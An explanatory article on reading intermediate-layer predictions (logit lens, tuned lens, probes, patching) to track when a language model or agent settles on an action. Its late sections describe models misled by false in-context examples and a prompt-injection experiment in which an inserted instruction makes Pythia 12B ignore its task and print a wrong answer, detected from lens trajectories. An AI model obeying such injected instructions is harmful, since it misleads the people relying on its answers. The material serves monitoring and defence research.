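# Reading intermediate-layer predictions to detect an agent's planning and decision changes

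## Predictions inside a network and what counts as a decision

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, computing each piece through a stack of layers. Users see only the last layer's output, but researchers can often convert the numbers at a middle layer into a readable prediction of a word the model may write next or, if the model runs an agent (a program that acts, for instance by editing files or moving through a game), an action it may take. If such readings are reliable, they could show when an agent settles on an action or revises a plan before any output appears. Whether they do depends on what a given reading measures and what counts as a decision.

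### How a transformer builds an output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through its layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately.

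A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream: the vector a transformer keeps at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. If h_ℓ is the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer computes, then

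h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual-stream vector into a score for every possible output token, and a standard normalization turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 300-token reply takes 300 of them.

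Since each layer only adds a correction, we can think of the stream as holding a running guess that the layers improve. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. If it is right, each layer's addition should point in a direction that lowers the prediction error. At every layer, it did so at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never larger than 0.05, but far stronger than random vectors of that length would give. Deleting any one layer other than the first also did almost no damage. This is decent evidence for gradual refinement on ordinary text, but it doesn't show that any particular choice forms gradually.

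### Three ways of reading the guess

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to an intermediate layer's state. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. In the notation above,

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalization and W_U the unembedding. ("Logits" are the scores before they become probabilities.) The formula amounts to setting everything that the remaining layers would have added to zero. When GPT-2 had to continue "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" on the way to the correct "oregressive". In another test the model had to copy the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and the word rose to the top only in the very last layers, although the network must have carried it in some form before that. So a token can be missing from the reading and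 present in the state. The lens also assumes that middle layers encode information the way the last layer does. In several model families they do not (researchers call the change from layer to layer representation drift), and a trained variant, the tuned lens, corrects for much of it.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used that variant in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to examine early predictions. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens in the language made up more than 75% of top predictions, compared with about a third of final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top predictions. An early top prediction is therefore closer to a default guess than to a preference for a particular output. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options became the top-ranked predictions within the first half of the network, and the remaining layers chose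 among them. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the top prediction switched repeatedly during this second stage.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from a network's internal activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector by learned weights and picks the label with the highest score. The label can be anything the researcher can record, such as the move an agent made ten steps later or whether a request was ambiguous. The logit lens, by contrast, can only return tokens. The drawback of a probe is that it has itself learned from data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a flexible enough probe can predict the label from unrelated features or fit noise, and they recommend simple probes wherever these suffice.

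Forced answering does not require access to activations. The researcher cuts off the written reasoning at some point and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many points shows how the answer changes as the reasoning grows. In the limiting case, the model answers without any written reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers. The model was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly, which is chance level, and 51.1% of the time after writing out its reasoning. Unlike a lens reading, a forced answer is actual behaviour, but it is the behaviour of an interrupted model. The interruption changes the input, and the extra forward pass may produce an answer that the uninterrupted run did not yet contain.

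### Layers, tokens and steps

A decision can form or change on three scales. Within one forward pass, the top prediction may be "left" at layer 10 and "right" at layer 20. As a model writes out its reasoning, it may first prefer to delete a file and some sentences later prefer to back it up. The commitment point is where the preferred action or answer stops changing. Between the steps of a task, an agent may act, see the result and change its plan. A change between steps can simply be a response to new information, but a change between layers cannot, because the network receives no new input during a forward pass.

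A layer readout measures only what happens between layers. Suppose a researcher applies the logit lens at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to write 500 tokens of reasoning and then act. The top prediction at the last layer will be the first word of the reasoning, perhaps "Okay", not the action that follows. A probe can be trained to predict the later action, but each reading still describes only one moment. To study the longer scales, the researcher has to compare readings across many tokens, or at the same point in successive steps.

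Han and colleagues did this across tokens with a probe for the final answer, using Qwen3.5-4B on their puzzle. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. If the probe had been reading a settled decision, one would expect it to stay accurate just after the model wrote the answer.

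### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An agent has three possible actions, "read", "edit" and "ask", each a single token, and its network has six layers. At the position just before the action word, a logit lens gives these probabilities, rescaled so that the three actions sum to 1:

| Layer | read | edit | ask | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | read |
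| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | edit |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | edit |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | ask |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | edit |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | edit |

The agent chooses "edit", which first leads at layer 2. The prediction depth, the layer after which the top prediction no longer changes, is 5, because "ask" leads at layer 4 and "edit" leads from layer 5 to the end. The three revisions between layers are from "read" to "edit" after layer 1, from "edit" to "ask" after layer 3, and back to "edit" after layer 4.

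"The layer where the answer appears" is ambiguous because it could mean layer 2 or layer 5. Prediction depth is also known only in hindsight, since an observer at layer 3 cannot tell that "edit" is about to lose its lead. Small lens errors can change both the prediction depth and the number of revisions. If the true values at layer 4 were 0.41 for "edit" and 0.39 for "ask", the prediction depth would fall from 5 to 2 and two of the three revisions would disappear.

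Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* to measure how hard an image is for a classifier, not to measure decisions. They read each layer's prediction by comparing the image's activations with those of the 30 most similar training images. Confusing or mislabelled images tended to have large depths, and predictions with small depths were more often correct. Belrose and colleagues later applied the measure to language models.

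### Decodable, used, decided

A reading like the one in the table might support any of three claims, each of which needs its own test: that information about the action can be decoded from the state, that the model uses this information, or that the model has decided.

The test for "decodable" is a probe's accuracy on held-out cases, which were not used to train it, compared with a suitable baseline. Chance is seldom a strong enough baseline. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes probes that predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether an agent will ask a question or act. Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "ask" case above a random "act" case, was close to a perfect 1.0 at middle to late layers. But on Qwen models, a classifier that used only features of the prompt, such as its words, reached 0.93–0.99, so nearly all of what the probe could predict was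 predictable without looking at the network's internal activity. Another common check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple or badly trained.

Showing that a model uses the information requires an intervention. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another to test whether it changes the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they replace one layer's state at one position with the state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris", so that state was enough to change the answer. Steering adds a direction, often one found by a probe, to the activations to see whether behaviour changes.

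Changing activations from which a probe can recover information may not change the model's output as expected. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied the carry in column addition in versions of Olmo-3-7B. Probes could recover the carry from the activations. Dalton then patched in activations from a matched problem with the opposite carry, which should have changed exactly one digit of the sum. The model never produced the predicted sum in 64 attempts, and steering along the probe's direction did not control the carry either. The model may still use the carry in a place or form that these interventions missed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that on trials where gpt-oss-20B gave the wrong item, a probe recovered the correct one 73% of the time.

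Saying that a model has "decided" on an action requires more evidence than either test provides alone. On held-out runs, the decoded action should stay the same from some point until the end, and intervening on the state at that point should change the action the model finally takes, not just its next word. The claim should also state whether it covers layers or tokens, because a prediction that is stable over the last ten layers of one forward pass can still change fifty tokens later.

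Han and colleagues show that a model's internal state can predict its next word accurately while predicting its final answer little better than a baseline. They studied runs in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its reasoning but ended with the right answer. Using the state just before the wrong name, they trained one probe to predict the upcoming name and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the second 22.1%, against 18.6%. They also patched in the state from just before a different candidate's name. The model then named that other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the patched state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any patch. The patching was exploratory, and they had not set an effect size in advance, so a weaker influence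 on the final answer remains possible.

The result did not hold when the same researchers tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. There, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had written any option letter, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 40 percentage points. The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task, but could not because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzle.

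## Representation drift in Pythia and the tuned lens that corrects for it

The logit lens returns a ranked list of words even when a middle layer encodes information differently from the last layer, and readers can't detect the mismatch from the list alone. Someone monitoring an agent for changes of plan could therefore mistake a change in how the network encodes a choice for a change in the choice itself.

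### Where the raw reading fails

Belrose and colleagues ran the logit lens on several families of open models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token (the word the model had just read) in more than half of the layers. On a sample passage, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B were not interpretable before layer 21. nostalgebraist had noticed the problem with GPT-Neo in 2021 and tried including the network's last layer in the lens, which helped only somewhat.

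In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found that the earliest layers of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, decode to input tokens. They attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, so a state that has barely changed from the input vector decodes to the input token. Such a reading reflects the model's input rather than its prediction of the next token.

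Even where the lens returns plausible words, it can favour some of them systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token v over a large body of text, once for the lens at layer ℓ, giving q_ℓ(v), and once for the model's final output, giving p(v). They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only if the two match:

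D_KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q_ℓ(v)]

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the result was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens's average probability for a typical token in the model's output was 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes.

If a lens has this kind of bias, its sequence of predictions can't be read as a rational forecaster's updates on evidence. A rational forecaster's current probability must equal the average it expects of its later ones, because if it expected to raise the probability later, it should raise it now. Suppose the lens gives the word "the" an average probability of 1% at layer 10 and the final layer gives it 5%. An observer could then predict an upward revision before seeing the prompt, so some of the movement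 between layers would come from the lens rather than the text. Removing the bias is only a minimum requirement, because a lens can be right on average over millions of tokens and still be wrong about a particular decision.

### What drifts in Pythia 12B

One cause is that the logit lens omits what the later layers add. If those additions are far from zero on average, the final normalization and unembedding receive vectors unlike any they normally process, and the output may be nonsense.

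A second cause is a few outlier dimensions, coordinates of the residual stream whose values vary far more than the others. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from that layer on. A lens that is sensitive to these coordinates will give different readings at layers 3 and 5 for reasons that may be unrelated to the prediction.

Belrose and colleagues also found a slower change underneath. For each layer they computed a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across many tokens. They scored the similarity of two such matrices, C₁ and C₂, as

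⟨C₁, C₂⟩ / (‖C₁‖ ‖C₂‖)

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator removes differences in overall size. Once they had taken out the two outliers, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is awkward for the logit lens because the final layer's encoding is the one it assumes everywhere. Covariance can't show by itself that the network is storing old information in a new way, since the arrival of new information would change it too.

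### A revision that never happened

A hypothetical network whose residual stream holds only two numbers illustrates the effect drift can have. With normalization left out, the unembedding uses the first number as the score for action A and the second as the score for action B. Every layer encodes an equally strong preference for A, but the direction that encodes it rotates by 30 degrees per layer.

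| Layer | State | Raw lens: probability of A | Raw lens: top action | Probability of A after undoing the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0.12 | B | 0.88 |
| 2 | (1, 1.73) | 0.32 | B | 0.88 |
| 3 | (1.73, 1) | 0.68 | A | 0.88 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 0.88 | A | 0.88 |

The network's preference never changed, but the raw readings look like an orderly switch from B to A. The probability of B starts at 88% and falls, A takes the lead after layer 2, and the probability of A then keeps rising. A monitor that raised an alarm at every revision between layers would raise a false alarm here.

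At layer 1, the correction matrix maps (x, y) to (y, −x), so (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), the state that the unembedding decodes as A. Layer 2 needs a smaller rotation, so each layer needs its own matrix. Drift can also hide a real revision. If the encoding rotated the other way, a network that predicted B at layer 1 before switching to A would store (2, 0) at that layer, and the raw lens would show A from the start.

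### Building the tuned lens

The model's actual output, written in terms of the state at layer ℓ, is

LayerNorm(h_ℓ + Σ_(k≥ℓ) F_k(h_k)) W_U

where the sum is the part that the logit lens sets to zero. Belrose and colleagues first replaced the zero with a constant vector b_ℓ, learned separately for each layer, which can stand in for the average of what comes later:

LogitLens(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

That handles a constant shift but not a rotation. They therefore added a learned matrix A_ℓ, which converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer, as the matrix in the invented example did:

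TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

A matrix followed by a constant shift is an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) the layer's translator. To find it, they leave the model itself unchanged, run it on ordinary text and adjust the translator to minimize the average of

D_KL(p_final ‖ TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ))

where p_final is the model's own output distribution. The training uses neither human labels nor the correct next word. Each translator starts as the identity map, so before training the tuned lens is simply the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

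### What the correction gains

The usual score for such readings is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It was also much less biased on GPT-Neo-2.7B. Paulo and colleagues found the same advantage in perplexity on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent model, though in Mamba's early layers even the tuned lens decoded the input tokens.

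Gupta and colleagues checked whether lens training caused the very common words that fill early predictions. On average, the tuned lens gave common tokens about the same probability at each layer as the final output did. A predictor with little information beyond word frequencies should do the same, even though it would rank the most frequent word first every time. The researchers also trained their own lenses with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated early-layer predictions.

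To test whether the translators correct for drift, Belrose and colleagues applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B at another and measured how much the prediction error rose. This transfer penalty was small for nearby layers. Across all pairs of layers, it had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the covariance matrices, so swapping translators generally raised the error less when the two layers' statistics were more alike. This is the best evidence that covariance drift reflects a change of encoding and not only new information. The penalty was larger when a translator moved from a layer with the outlier dimensions to a layer without them than in the opposite direction.

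Agents usually run on fine-tuned models, so it matters whether a lens trained on the base model still works after fine-tuning. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a 2023 chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna directly. On general text, the LLaMA lens's divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's, and on a set of assistant conversations the two did not differ significantly. An agent that has gone through long reinforcement learning may have moved further from its base model than Vicuna did.

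The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about when a model's answers settle. Using 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found the point in training after which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. They compared that point with prediction depth, the layer at which the answer settles, expecting questions learned late in training to settle late in the network. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. They also used the tuned lens's prediction trajectories to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that hijack a model.

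### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A lens could match the final output well and still rely on features that play no part in producing it. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that matter most to the tuned lens. They measured the influence of a direction v on a function f, such as the lens, by

σ(v; f) = E[D_KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))]

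"Erasing" a direction means replacing the state's component along it with that component's average over the dataset. The search finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens but a weak one on the model, as some would if the lens relied on irrelevant features. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even the directions that least affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

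A second test, stimulus–response alignment, measures whether changing a layer's state moves the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction in the same direction. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the state's values along the ten most influential directions at a layer with values from a different, randomly chosen text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's prediction, and the response is the change in the model's final prediction. The two agreed more closely at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both tests used small models and ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about the particular features behind an agent's choice of action.

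### A lens that shows the answer too early

Learned lenses usually show the final answer at earlier layers than the logit lens does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language-model agents, takes this to mean that factual information emerges much earlier in the network than the raw lens suggests. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gives an example from a 12-layer model of unusual design. A learned lens raised decoding accuracy in the model's middle layers from about 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. When the model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", the raw lens showed the relevant words only from layer 9, but the tuned lens found "worst" among the words that layer 3 promotes and "opposite" at layer 5.

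Six layers is a large shift in a twelve-layer network. Some of it may come from the choice of readings, since Oskin reports the raw lens only at the final position and the tuned lens at whichever position fits the task best. At layer 3, "worst" ranked fifth, and it came first only in the last layers, so what the tuned lens found at layer 3 was at most one input to the answer.

Early answers in general may also come from the lens itself. Suppose an agent's network encodes by layer 8 that a file is locked, but doesn't combine this with the user's instructions and select the action "ask" until layer 20. If locked files led to "ask" in 95% of the runs used to train the lens, the translator for layer 8 can lower its loss by mapping "locked" onto "ask". The tuned lens will then show "ask" with a probability of about 95% at layer 8. This is a good forecast, but the network has not selected an action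 at that layer. On an unusual run where the user has said to edit the file anyway, the reading would change from "ask" to "edit", and an observer would wrongly conclude that the network had first selected "ask" and then changed its decision.

Some experiments support this eventual-output bias. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the researchers who developed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* criticize the tuned lens because it tends to skip to the final answer on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. Barez and colleagues likewise report that it skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. This is a serious weakness for studying planning, because a plan consists largely of intermediate steps.

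Belrose and colleagues had a good reason for training the lens on the model's own output. A probe trained on correct answers can learn to solve the task itself, in which case its predictions reflect knowledge that the model lacks. A lens trained only to imitate the model gains nothing by solving the task, and an affine map can do little computation of its own. But this doesn't show that the lens identifies the layer at which the model reaches a prediction, because training rewards the lens for predicting the final output as early as it can.

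The causal tests don't settle the matter either. In the locked-file example, erasing "locked" at layer 8 would stop the lens from showing "ask" and would probably stop the agent from asking. The lens would therefore pass both tests at layer 8, twelve layers before the decision. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes a related fault that the tests can detect. The lens may rely on directions that merely predict what attention will bring in later from other positions. Erasing such a direction would change the lens's output but not the model's.

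Gupta and colleagues got better evidence about timing from an experiment that didn't use the lens. They took the state of Pythia 6.9B while it was judging whether a text was positive or negative and patched it, layer by layer, into runs where the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after a patch in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in the later layers. This change closely matched the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. So the lens got the timing right for the set of possible answers, but the experiment doesn't test whether it is right about when the model picks one of them.

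In the same study, later layers replace most of the tuned lens's early top predictions. This is also evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that the lens can generally predict the final output from the first layers. The risk is greatest in the middle of the network, where the state contains enough information to predict a choice that later layers have yet to compute.

### Letting the rest of the network do the translating

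Li and Janson built a different lens with far fewer learned parameters. Their Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens runs the rest of the real network from the state at some layer, but at the last token position it replaces the output of every later attention layer with a constant vector. These vectors are trained to keep the result as close as possible to the model's normal output. The later multilayer perceptrons work as usual. Since information from other positions can arrive only through attention, the lens tests whether the last position already holds enough to produce the output.

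On GPT-2-XL, the OCA lens matched the final output much better than the tuned lens. Its loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. Li and Janson also repeated the two causal comparisons using a way of finding the important directions that takes less compute, and the OCA lens did significantly better on both at all layers. The tuned lens's affine map is therefore not the most faithful translation available.

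The OCA lens has its own drawback for finding the layer at which a network makes a decision. It still runs the later perceptrons, so in the locked-file example they might turn "locked" into "ask" inside the lens, just as they would in the model. An early "ask" would then show only that the last position needs nothing more from the rest of the text, not that the network had made the choice by that layer. The logit lens is weaker at finding information, but it adds no computation beyond the final readout, so a clear, early reading from it is stronger evidence of a choice already made, provided that drift and bias are not the cause.

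### Raw and learned lenses compared in 2026

In recent measurements, the tuned lens did better than the raw lens in some tests and worse in others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lens readings to choose the layer at which to steer a model. On geography questions, the raw lens scored 0.002 at layer 27 of a Qwen model and a tuned lens scored 0.576, so the layer contained information that the raw lens had missed. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the raw lens picked the best layer for steering, or one nearly as good, in four of five families of tasks, while the tuned lens did so in only one. For analogies, steering at the tuned lens's chosen layer gave only 8% of the best achievable effect. The paper explains that the steering method adds a direction which is then read through the model's own normalization and unembedding, and the raw lens measures what can be read in this way.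 A learned correction can find information in a form on which this kind of steering has little effect.

Tuned lenses also transfer poorly to some inputs. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to the vectors that represent pieces of an image inside a language model, and counted how many gave an interpretable word. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and did worse in the other three. In one combination it helped at early layers but fell by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can explain closed ones, found no sign that swapping one lens for the other significantly affected its results in an exploratory check with 100 yes/no prompts and a single random seed.

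Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, come closest to using a tuned lens to track a decision. They asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object and followed the probability of "yes" through the layers. This probability fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before it converged. The predicted answer flipped between "yes" and "no" more often when they added noise to the image or when the object was less prominent. They suggest that these conditions prolong the model's internal deliberation.

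The flips are regularly linked to noise, so they are unlikely to be purely random error. But the researchers trained their lenses only on text, and a lens may become less accurate as images become stranger. The readings also varied with the object's colour, which had no bearing on the answer. A simple probe could identify the colour in 62–68% of cases from the "yes" and "no" values across all layers, but in only 14% from the final "yes" and "no" scores, where chance was 12%. Some of the movement between layers therefore followed the object's colour, so a flip in the reading does not necessarily mean that the model's answer changed.

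## Language models misled by their prompt: answers that change between layers

When the top prediction flips partway through a network, an observer rarely knows whether the model's answer really changed. Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty by using an input they know changes the answer, such as a set of false examples or an injected instruction, and comparing the predictions at each layer with those from an ordinary run.

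### False examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. The labels were correct in one condition and all shifted by the same rule in the other, so that in a toy dataset every vegetable was labelled "sport". Across 14 classification tasks, the 2021 model GPT-J was on average 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 false examples than after 40 true ones. The model was mostly copying the error, since on tasks with more than two labels it chose the shifted label about twice as often as it did without examples.

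The researchers then used the logit lens to read the answer at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. On all but two datasets, GPT-J's accuracy curves separated between layers 13 and 14. Accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones, so stopping at layer 16 beat running the whole network on all but one dataset. All eleven models they tested, including three instruction-tuned ones, did better at some middle layer than at the last, which the paper calls overthinking.

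To find the cause, the researchers switched off parts of the late layers by setting their output to zero. The table gives average accuracy with false examples, in percent; the standard errors are about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Late attention off | Late perceptrons off | Late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
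| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, late attention accounts for nearly the whole effect, and switching it off lowered performance by only one point when the examples were true. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals made a clear difference.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each fetch information from earlier positions. Using only the toy dataset, they picked the five GPT-J heads that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. Zeroing these five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across the 14 real tasks, while zeroing five random heads did little. On the toy dataset, the chosen heads also raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with −0.04 for random heads. When only half the examples were false, zeroing the chosen heads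 reduced the gap by only about 15% on average, and the gap widened on two of the five tasks reported separately in the paper's main text.

This is good evidence that GPT-J uses what these heads copy, but weaker evidence that it first predicts the right answer and then changes it. With the late layers turned off, GPT-J scored 64.0% after true examples and 47.7% after false ones, so more than half of the final gap already existed at layer 16. The accuracy measure is also adjusted. On two-label tasks, it counts an answer as right if the true label's probability is above that label's median for the dataset, even if the false label is more probable. Measured accuracy can therefore fall without a change in the top prediction.

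In a smaller test, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" in a sentiment task, and the early readings were no better than chance. This hints that the middle layers connect a text with words that fit its meaning, before late attention brings in the pattern of the examples.

### The same effect through the tuned lens

The logit lens gives poor readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on them with the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's encoding before decoding it. On SICK, a test of how two sentences relate, accuracy with false examples peaked at about 0.40–0.45 in an early layer of BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, then fell to chance by the last layer.

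Overthinking is therefore not just an artefact of the raw lens. The tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early, which should have hidden the effect. But the tuned lens's training text contained few prompts with systematically false labels, so a translator may have learned to turn "these sentences agree" into the matching word, as with "locked" and "ask" in the earlier example. The raw readings of GPT-J don't have this weakness, because the raw lens isn't trained.

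### Detecting injected instructions in Pythia 12B

If misleading inputs produce unusual prediction trajectories, a monitor might detect an attack from the trajectory alone. Belrose and colleagues tested this with prompt injections on nine multiple-choice tasks. They added a message to each few-shot prompt telling Pythia 12B to ignore all other instructions and print a specific wrong answer, which they had picked at random from the options.

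The researchers recorded the log probability of each possible answer at every layer or, for two-option tasks, the difference between the two log probabilities. They combined these numbers into one list per prompt and ran two standard outlier detectors on the lists. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that become isolated after only a few splits. The local outlier factor (LOF) flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. Both detectors were trained only on normal prompts, so they could not adapt to the attack. The researchers also tested a baseline that did not use predictions and instead measured how far the state at one middle layer was from its normal range.

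The scores below are AUCs for ranking injected prompts as more unusual than normal ones; chance is 0.5. The last column gives the model's accuracy (F1 score for MC TACO) without and with the attack.

| Task | Tuned lens, forest | Tuned lens, LOF | Logit lens, forest | Logit lens, LOF | Middle-layer baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
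| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 |
| MNLI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
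| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

Detection with the tuned lens was perfect or nearly perfect on BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI and QQP, where the attack made accuracy collapse. It was weak on ARC-Easy and SciQ, where the model still often answered correctly. This suggests that the detectors respond partly to the attack's effect on the answer. Two tasks don't fit this pattern. Detection was perfect on SST-2 although accuracy fell only to about half, and it was poor on MC TACO although the attack reduced the model's score to nearly zero.

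The middle-layer baseline matched or beat the better tuned-lens detector on eight of the nine tasks. The trajectory did better only on ARC-Challenge, scoring 0.81 against the baseline's 0.57. A monitor therefore hardly needs to follow the prediction through the layers to catch this attack. The trajectory is easier to interpret, because it shows which answer gained probability and at which layers, while the baseline shows only that a state is unusual. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two would work better than either alone.

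The test was also easy because every injected prompt contained nearly the same sentence, and a plain text search for it would have caught them all. To show that a trajectory reveals a changed answer and not just a strange prompt, researchers would need to include similar messages that don't change the answer.

### Prediction depth, difficulty and error

Prediction depth, the layer at which an answer settles, is a simpler statistic than the whole trajectory. In the comparison with training described earlier, Belrose and colleagues found that answers Pythia 12B learned late in training also tended to settle late in the network. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two was positive on all eleven tasks they list. It was lowest on RTE (0.156) and highest on PiQA (0.660), with the other nine tasks between 0.39 and 0.59.

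The correlation concerns when an answer becomes fixed, not whether it is right. On LogiQA, where it was 0.498, Pythia's accuracy was only 21.4%.

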